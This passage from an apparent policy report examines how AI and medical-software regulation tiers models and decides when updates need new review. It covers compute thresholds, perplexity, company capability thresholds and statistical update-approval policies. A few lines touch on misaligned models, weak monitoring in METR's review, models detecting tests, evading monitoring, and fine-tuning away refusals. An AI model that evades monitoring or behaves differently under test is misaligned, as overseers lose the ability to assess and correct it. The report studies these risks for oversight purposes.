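The argument for regulating models by their declared use is convincing for harms that come from a particular use, such as discrimination in hiring. It is less convincing for a model's ability to break into computer networks or help make a weapon, since no company will state that as its product's purpose. A rule that applies only once a use is declared would also miss a model that its developer uses only internally.

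### When a change leads to a new review

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the rules, after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

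The exception follows the same idea as the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the checks behind it can be weaker. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so it can both write and approve the plan. For medical software, however, a notified body is already involved.

Responsibility can also pass to another company. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a business takes on the provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model.

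The rule on substantial modification applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models again rely on compute. Further training by the original developer generally counts as part of the same model's life cycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is one third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

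For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is at about 3.3 × 10^24. Suppose a company fine-tunes that model, meaning that it trains the model further on its own examples, using 10^21 operations. Then

10^21 ÷ 10^25 = 0.0001 = 0.01%.

The company would need to use more than 3,000 times as much compute to reach the line. 10^21 operations is already a lot for a fine-tune. By the rule of thumb above, it is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would use 6 × 10^18 operations, or 0.00006% of the original training compute.

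The one-third rule sensibly spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for customer service or for their own documents from having to document a general-purpose model. But it measures the computing used to make a change, which may have little to do with the change's effect. Experiments covered later in the report found that small fine-tunes can alter a model's behaviour widely. The amount of computing is irrelevant to the FDA's test, so the retrained skin program from the first section could raise serious concerns under that test even though the change would be far too small to count under the Commission's rule.

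A company below the one-third threshold that builds a high-risk system must still assess that system as a whole. Products outside the high-risk tier leave a gap. Such a company could fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and offer it as a general assistant without becoming the provider of a new model.

The original developer's updates get more attention under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to update their safety reports when they have reason to think the original justification no longer holds. This is closer to the FDA's approach, but it relies on the company to notice the problem. The European Parliament points out that following the code, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards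 for general-purpose models.

None of these triggers deals well with an agent whose behaviour changes without anyone modifying it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026; research part-funded by Microsoft) observes that the user sets an agent's goal while the agent chooses the means. The agent's behaviour can then shift as it accumulates interactions. The paper also argues that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they use the models but not where the weaknesses are. The customer is most likely to see a shift in behaviour, but may not know enough about the model to recognise it.

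### What the EU can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

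The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. So the EU can now enforce the tier it bases largely on compute, but not yet the tier based on use or that tier's rule on substantial modification.

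Some of the other amendments affect what the tiers measure. The European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A system does not qualify just because it is part of a regulated product. This makes the high-risk tier depend even more on what the provider says the system is for.

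Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this and any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider therefore can't avoid the ban by describing its product as a general image generator. With this ban, the EU has written a rule based on what a system will do when someone asks. The same wording could in principle cover other dangerous outputs, though such a rule is easier to write for a single kind of image than for everything a general-purpose model might do.

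The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. A single regulator can then examine the model and the product together. When a separate company builds the product, national authorities generally supervise it, so oversight of the model and the product remains split.

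The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mainly gained time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't change those requirements. The Omnibus may still ease the burden on medical software, because it lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements that duplicate those in device law.

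### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The law thus uses training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities and revenue as a proxy for whether its developer can afford to comply.

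The law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. It doesn't require a permit. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

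A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. A company could choose a strict or lax test, but the public could read it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the use of models they haven't released.

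New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Wang and colleagues use an earlier version of the bill as an example of confused drafting. It defined AI in a way that fitted programs that make predictions or recommendations, but its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly about generative models.

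In both states, compute determines which models the law covers, and the developer's own capability thresholds then determine how those models are treated. How well this oversight works depends heavily on how good those thresholds are.

### Capability thresholds inside the companies

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do and the protections it would then need. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High for biology if, for example, it could meaningfully help a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter security and safeguards at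 each higher level.

This approach tiers models by a property, dangerous capability, that the medical schemes do not use. It applies regardless of what the company says its product is for. The hard part is deciding when to retest an updated model, and the companies have tried several triggers.

| Framework | What would call for new tests |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of progress in fine-tuning |
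| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, an update with unexpectedly large gains, or a major change in deployment, such as releasing the weights |

Effective compute adjusts for better training methods. If a company doubles its compute and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold. This is a better measure than raw compute, but someone has to estimate the efficiency gain. The time limits cover improvements that compute doesn't capture.

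OpenAI's trigger is more flexible but partly circular, because a company has to test an update to find out whether its gains are unexpectedly large. OpenAI deals with this by running automated tests widely and saving more thorough investigations for models that do well on them. This works as long as the automated tests detect the relevant abilities.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a problem for any trigger that depends on the size of an improvement. AI capability has no interval scale like temperature's, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark might be a trivial step or a large one. This is a problem for a rule like "retest after a big improvement", but not for a threshold such as "can help a novice make a known pathogen", which only requires determining whether the model is above or below a line.

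A company can also try to make one assessment cover several models, which has the same appeal as a change plan. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes Anthropic's claim that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. The next assessment, which METR examined in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, had a narrower scope. It covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so a stronger successor needed a new argument.

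Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports on the models it has as of a certain date, including unreleased ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review before the company uses a new model internally, a stage that release-based rules don't cover. An assessment tied to a date can still become outdated quickly if the company finishes a better model soon afterward.

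The same report describes how Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can be reasonable, since early ones were often vague. But an AI company can revise its framework on its own, whereas a device maker generally needs a new application to relax a pass mark in its change plan. California requires large developers to publish material changes and their reasons within 30 days, but the changes don't need a regulator's approval.

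Capability thresholds also stop working when the tests are too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated: models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. The company then has to rely on judgment about less clear-cut evidence. The commentator Mowshowitz had warned of this earlier in the year in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model at ASL-3, but thought the process for reaching such decisions was breaking down.

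### How well compute tracks capability

Compute has advantages as a legal trigger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone designs a test. For years it also tracked capability fairly well, because the best models were usually the ones trained with the most compute.

Recent figures from Anthropic weaken that link. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic researcher clarified that the figure includes training after the initial stage, which California also counts.

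So a model can be among the best in the world without being a frontier model under Californian law. The law probably still covers Anthropic. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If either did, Anthropic has to publish a framework, but it would not have to publish transparency reports for models below that threshold, however capable they are.

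The EU's lower threshold works better. A training run of 5 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but five times the EU's. That margin will shrink as training becomes more efficient. If a certain level of ability takes 5 × 10^25 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 5.6 × 10^24 after two, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

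A fixed threshold can at the same time cover too many models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the first model above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, in February 2025, and projected about 30 notable ones by the start of 2027. Kaplan's remark about overestimates is a reason to treat that number with caution, but over time a fixed line will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. Regulators can correct that error by granting exemptions. Missing a dangerous model below the line is worse, because its developer may never have to contact them.

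The link is weaker partly because developers have changed how they train models. A model first learns to predict text during pretraining. It then goes through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Epoch AI reports that most language models used to get 100 times more pretraining than post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques made it worthwhile to do much more post-training, and GPT-5 used less total training compute than the older GPT-4.5.

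Suppose a developer uses 10^25 operations to pretrain a model and 10^23 to post-train it. Increasing the post-training tenfold raises the total from 1.01 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25, or about 9%. The model might become much better at mathematics or hacking, but anyone watching total compute would see only a small update.

Compute thresholds also usually count only the final training run. Epoch AI points out that companies first spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. A competitor that learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. backslashN worries that capable models might therefore soon come from computing clusters too small to be covered by international agreements that would monitor large ones.

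Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is a reasonable first filter if the threshold is low and regulators can add models that fall below it, as the Commission can using Annex XIII. California's law has no comparable way to designate an individual model, although a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027.

### Perplexity as an alternative

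In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^loss.

Lower perplexity is better. If a model gives the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen at random among four equally likely tokens each time.

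As Kaplan describes the proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of shared limits, defined by loss together with other measures. No company would go past a limit before it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Each limit would be a tier boundary, with safeguards required before crossing it. Loss would also be a better measure than compute in one respect, because it falls when training becomes more efficient, even if the number of operations stays the same.

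Anthropic published a reply on 4 December with its own loss curve and several objections. The main objection is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reproduces figures from the reply that compare loss with scores on a capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
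| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored lower than o3. If the companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

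Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. According to oaoage, their losses were almost identical, and they scored 130, 133 and 140. A regulator using loss to decide when an updated model needs a new review would have seen no reason to review either update.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes from OpenAI's own graph that most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from sources other than pretraining. The graph shows little difference in pretraining between the two models, which are nearly three years apart. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity a useful measure, especially since pretraining has started to improve quickly again.

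Comparing companies is harder because their models can divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If the first divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their average losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this, but not for differences in training data or test text. oaoage reports Anthropic's view that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the numbers themselves.

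Anthropic also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised the same problem with the FDA's grid. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure is adopted, but some of the best evidence for Anthropic's argument comes from OpenAI's own models. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, so the two positions are closer than they appear.

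Anthropic prefers a combination of measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These measures are closer to what a regulator would want to know than a count of operations is, but they are much harder for an outsider to check.

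### How far a company's own assessment can carry a tier

METR's reviews of the August risk report are some of the best evidence on whether outsiders can rely on such assessments. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low.

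METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

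METR's reason for agreeing matters when models are reviewed repeatedly. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a slightly more capable model with the same safeguards may well be safe too. But if it is safe because it lacks certain abilities, the argument weakens as models become more capable. An assessment like this can support a low tier for the models it covers, but it provides little evidence about their successors.

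Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A reviewer working from the company's own document can find gaps in the argument more easily than facts the company missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, even with access to the evidence, both METR's researchers and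 Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

Readers are in an even weaker position because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, like the one behind the FDA's proposed master files. But METR has no authority over Anthropic. It can publish its view that a model may have crossed a threshold, but Anthropic decides whether to treat the model as having crossed it.

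## What formal arguments show about tiers and repeated updates

A device maker with a change plan and an AI company with its own capability thresholds both decide, at each update, whether the new version is good enough to release. Statisticians have worked out how these repeated decisions can go wrong even when a company follows its rules honestly.

### How approved updates add up to a decline

Suppose a program catches 90% of cancers, and its maker may release any new version that is at most 2 percentage points worse than the last one. The maker might accept small losses to make the program faster or cheaper. Five permitted updates can then lower the detection rate from 90% to 80%. If the maker has to compare each version with the original instead, the rate can't fall below 88%.

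Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials in which each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last. Even a perfectly accurate test would pass all five updates, so the decline doesn't depend on bad luck.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates several policies for approving updates automatically. A company can propose any change, including a harmful one, and the policy evaluates it using data collected after release. A new version is acceptable if its sensitivity or specificity is higher than a reference version's and neither is more than 5 points lower. The policies differ mainly in which version they use as the reference.

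In one simulation, each proposed update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates with each update. A single update looks like a reasonable trade-off, but after two updates both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement.

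| Policy | Final sensitivity, steadily worsening proposals | Final sensitivity, rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | Useless | 71.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, but proven improvements refill the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% |

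Comparing each new version with the last one allowed a loss of about 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing it with the original prevented that loss but did poorly in the second simulation, where about 43 versions passed. Once the models had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original.

The FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the last version helps, but later improvements can still be lost. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 80%, later versions reach 90%, and the margin is 2 points for both comparisons. Six declines of 2 points each can then bring sensitivity down to 78% without failing either comparison. To prevent this, the maker also has to compare each new version with the best earlier one, as required by the policies in the last two rows of the table.

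### Wrong approvals by chance

Real tests also make mistakes. The change plan section gave a 64% chance of at least one wrong approval in 20 tests with a 5% error rate, and that holds even if the maker collects fresh data every time. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give the general formula

P(at least one wrong approval) = 1 − (1 − η)^G,

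where η is the chance that one bad update passes and G is the number of bad updates tested. With one a month for five years, the probability is 95%.

These figures assume that every proposal is bad, which is too pessimistic for most companies. If only 4 of the 20 updates are unacceptable, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 19%. But many companies use looser rules than a 5% test. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined the common rule of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on new data. The share was highest for small gains, at 38% to 64% of accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a point or less.

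A subtler mistake is to approve an update because the test found no significant harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with one that requires evidence that any loss is within the tolerance. In simulations, an update that was slightly too harmful for one of 32 subgroups passed the first rule in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. Under the first rule, a company with a small, noisy test is more likely to get its update approved.

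China's device regulator uses something close to the first rule. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a maker that retrains its model on new data needs a new submission only if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Using the registered version as a fixed reference protects well against bio-creep. But unless the regulator also sets a minimum sample size, a maker that tests on 100 patients will rarely find a significant difference, even if there is one.

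### What the remedies cost

The usual remedy is an error budget, in which the maker fixes the total chance of a wrong approval in advance and divides it among the updates, so each one faces a stricter test. Sun and colleagues give update number r a share of 6/(π²r²) of the total. These shares never add up to more than 1, so the maker doesn't need to know how many updates will follow.

Stricter tests need more data. Suppose two equally good versions of the feeding tube software from the change plan section disagree on 6% of misplaced tubes. The maker wants a 90% chance of showing that the new version is no more than 2 percentage points worse.

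| Approach | Chance of any wrong approval in 20 bad updates | Misplaced tubes needed per test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error rate for every test | 64% | About 1,300 |
| 5% divided equally among 20 tests | 5% | About 2,500 |
| 5% divided among unlimited updates | Under 5% | About 3,900 for the 20th update and 5,000 for the 100th |

If 20 of every 1,000 tubes are misplaced, even the first row requires 65,000 X-rays for each update. The plan in that section used only 400 misplaced tubes. In a test of that size, a version that is truly 3 points worse than the last would still score within the plan's 2-point limit about one time in five. If the maker assumes nothing about how often the versions disagree, a single test needs about 53,000 misplaced tubes by Zhang and colleagues' formula. In their experiments on images of digits, the strict procedure never approved a new model because there was too little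 data.

Reusing test data would be cheaper but could let the developer learn the answers. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an updated program matches a trustworthy method on every stored test case and gets everything else wrong. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes giving the developer only coarse results, such as pass or fail. A statistician can then list the possible sequences of results and control the error rate across all of them.

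Simulated data avoids the shortage if a good simulator exists. Sun and colleagues tested AI programs that analyse drug studies and product experiments and revise themselves repeatedly. False-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%, when nobody validated the updates, but stayed below 5% with a lifetime error budget. The programs kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that the best valid updates would have given. But a simulator of drug absorption is much easier to trust than one of patients describing chest pain to a chatbot.

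Approval policies can also delay improvements. When Feng and colleagues simulated a model that improved as data accumulated, nearly all the policies ended with about 95% sensitivity. Averaged over the whole run, however, sensitivity was 92% if the company released every update and 82.5% under the budget policy. They also found that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit. They suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

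### Changing patients and locked versions

Feng and colleagues' guarantees assume a stable population and representative monitoring data. When they let the ranking of the models change over time, the budget policy did worse on average than never updating. Monitoring data can also be hard to interpret. To judge a blood test for early cancer, a company may have to wait 30 months for diagnoses, and the test results will have influenced which patients doctors investigated.

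Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* that regulators should worry less about whether an algorithm is locked. They think the main risks, all of which can affect a locked algorithm, are covariate shift (a change in the mix of patients), concept drift (a change in how the inputs relate to the disease) and instability, which can lead a model to treat similar patients differently. They therefore want regulators to focus more on continuous monitoring and less on plans for future changes.

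Their premise that a locked model can become unsafe is correct, but how quickly this happens varies. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, but warns that drift may be greater at hospitals with more diverse patients.

The argument for putting less effort into plans is weaker. Monitoring finds a bad update only after patients have used it, whereas a change plan can stop it beforehand. Monitoring also involves repeated tests, so it has the same multiplicity problem. A monthly check with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monitoring still needs a fixed reference too, or it will miss a slow decline, just as a policy that compares each version only with the last would.

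### Updates that spread beyond their purpose

Change plans and the EU AI Act's exception for predetermined changes both assume that an update mostly changes what the developer said it would. Usama and Qadir (2026) make this assumption testable in *Where Did the Update Go?*. Before training, the developer commits to a region of inputs where behaviour should change. Any changed decision outside that region counts as leakage.

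A limit on the total amount of change wouldn't work, because a useful update is supposed to change some decisions. One update targeted 8.9% of the inputs and changed 23.7% of the decisions on them. That is 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would exceed a total limit of 2% even if it changed nothing else.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal leakage either. After one model received medical training, its accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of its decisions there changed and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. In the updates that used a common lightweight fine-tuning method to teach a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the declared region.

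Usama and Qadir reduced leakage by also training the new model to copy the old one's decisions on ordinary prompts. They then needed only a few hundred to a few thousand unlabelled examples to show that leakage was below 5%. This takes much less work than measuring accuracy because nobody has to decide which answer is right. But the limits add up over repeated updates, so five updates that each leak up to 5% could together change up to a quarter of the decisions outside every declared region.

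The method worked for multiple-choice questions but not for open-ended chat. Processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, and no update could pass. So nobody yet has a good way to show that an update to a medical chatbot stayed within its declared scope.

### A general-purpose assistant under the highest-category rule

Tiers have a formal problem of their own when a product has many uses. The IMDRF's highest-category rule can be written as

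category = the maximum of c(u) over all declared uses u,

where c(u) is the category for use u alone in the 2014 two-factor table.

A user of an assistant that will discuss anything might describe a drooping face, ask whether it is a stroke and act on the answer. If every possible use counts, this one is enough to put the assistant in category IV, along with every other assistant that answers such questions. A tier that contains all general-purpose assistants can't help a regulator decide which of them need more attention.

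But the category depends on what the IMDRF calls an accurate and complete definition statement from the manufacturer. If the company says its assistant is for writing and general information, there are no medical uses to take the maximum over, so the assistant is outside the scheme, even though the model and its answers are the same as they would be if the company had listed medical uses.

Counting foreseeable uses instead of declared ones would bring the assistant back into the tiering system, but again in category IV. A regulator could also add up the expected harm from each use rather than taking the maximum. Suppose the assistant has a billion conversations a month, 0.5% of them concern urgent symptoms, and one in 10,000 of those leads to serious harm. Then 500 people a month would be seriously harmed by a product that has no category when only declared uses count. The total would be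 a better measure of risk, but calculating it requires usage data that only the company has and harm rates that nobody knows before release.

### Is the finished device the right thing to evaluate?

Medical regulators avoid much of this problem by evaluating finished devices. This works for a product with a declared medical use, but the assistant sold without one never gets a medical evaluation, even though it is already finished. The approach also misses abilities unrelated to the declared use. The FDA (2026) says its proposed tests are meant to find out whether a device "performs as intended", which doesn't cover what else the device can do.

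Shared components are another difficulty. Suppose 40 manufacturers each use the same model in a device, an update introduces a dangerous flaw, and each manufacturer's tests have an 80% chance of finding it. On average, 8 devices will still have the flaw. If the supplier first runs an equally good, independent test, the average falls to 1.6. The benefit would be smaller if everyone's tests tended to miss the same flaws, but it is a good reason to test at both levels.

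*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) argues that regulators should consider the whole system around a device, including the staff, the workflow and the insurer, because even the finished device is too narrow a target. Its main premise is that the results of medical AI vary more between testing and practice than those of a typical drug or device.

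One supporting example is computer-aided detection for mammograms, which did not improve doctors' performance in practice. In another, an update makes an alarm sound 15 minutes earlier with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. Nurses who see nothing wrong when it sounds might learn to ignore it, even though the new version looks better. In a third example, doctors may overrule the software, but the insurer pays only for what the software recommends.

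These examples show that testing the software alone can give the wrong answer, but they don't show how often this happens. Gerke and colleagues also point out that a fully autonomous system could be more predictable, since a regulator could retest each update on a reference set of patients without having to consider how doctors would respond. A predictable system can still do a lot of harm, so this point is compatible with the FDA's grid, where autonomy increases risk.

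Applied in full, Gerke and colleagues' approach might mean authorising a device for a particular hospital and its trained users. With 1,000 devices and 1,000 hospitals, that could require a million decisions, and they accept that it is not feasible. They recommend smaller steps, such as testing with real clinical teams, retraining users periodically and monitoring how usage changes.

### Models as regulatory targets

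In their case against regulating general-purpose models, Wang and colleagues argue that rules for these models end up broad but shallow, because the models' uses share little except technical features. They contrast the models with programs for screening job applicants, borrowers and tenants, which all raise the same concerns, so regulators can write sensible common rules for them.

That holds for most everyday harms but not for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon has that ability in every product built on it, unless the product's filters block it. This also weakens the claim that only technical features are left to regulate. Wang and colleagues object that benchmark scores are often weak evidence of performance on real tasks, and that evaluators have no clear target when a model has no specific purpose. Their objection holds for a broad question,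 such as whether a model is safe, but much less for a specific one, such as whether it can break into a particular network.

The paper's argument about proxies is stronger. It compares compute thresholds to EU rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. An AI company could likewise stay under a compute threshold by reaching the same capability with less compute.

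Wang and colleagues nonetheless accept technical rules as a last resort, which covers much of what supporters of model rules want. The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, rules on uses must be impractical, and the benefits must outweigh the costs. They think catastrophic harm might qualify, because remedies afterwards may come too late.

Supporters can also cite several of Wang and colleagues' own observations. There are only a few leading developers, they control access to their models, and many other companies depend on them. Although a developer can't foresee every use of its model, a small company that builds an app on it can't inspect the model's training. Fine-tuning also mixes the two companies' contributions, so a court may struggle to tell which one caused a harmful answer.

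Rules could instead apply to the developer as a company. A company's security, testing and internal use of AI continue from one model to the next, so regulators wouldn't face a new target with every update. The FDA already does something similar when it lets a manufacturer with a good quality system carry out its own change plan. But a good process doesn't guarantee a safe model, and a revenue threshold like California's would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Company rules seem best suited to security and record-keeping, and capability tests to deciding how to treat each model.

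### Approval before release

Approval regulation is a stricter option that requires a company to obtain a licence, based on test results, before it can sell its product. Carpenter and Ezell examine its use for frontier AI in *An FDA for AI*. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider such a regime, but recommends that they first pursue several measures to make it workable. The case for copying drug or device approval rests on assumptions that hold much better for a narrow medical program than for frontier AI.

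| Assumption | Feeding tube software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can define the product | One program with one intended use | One model in many products, with frequent updates |
| Tests predict behaviour after release | Future X-rays resemble the test images | Users can ask anything, and some models detect tests |
| Harm begins after approval | An unreleased program affects no patients | Developers use unreleased models, and someone could steal one |
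| A company can withdraw the product | The manufacturer can recall it | Nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded |
| Reviewers can judge the evidence | They can compare its output with the right answer | Outside experts may disagree about what the evidence means |

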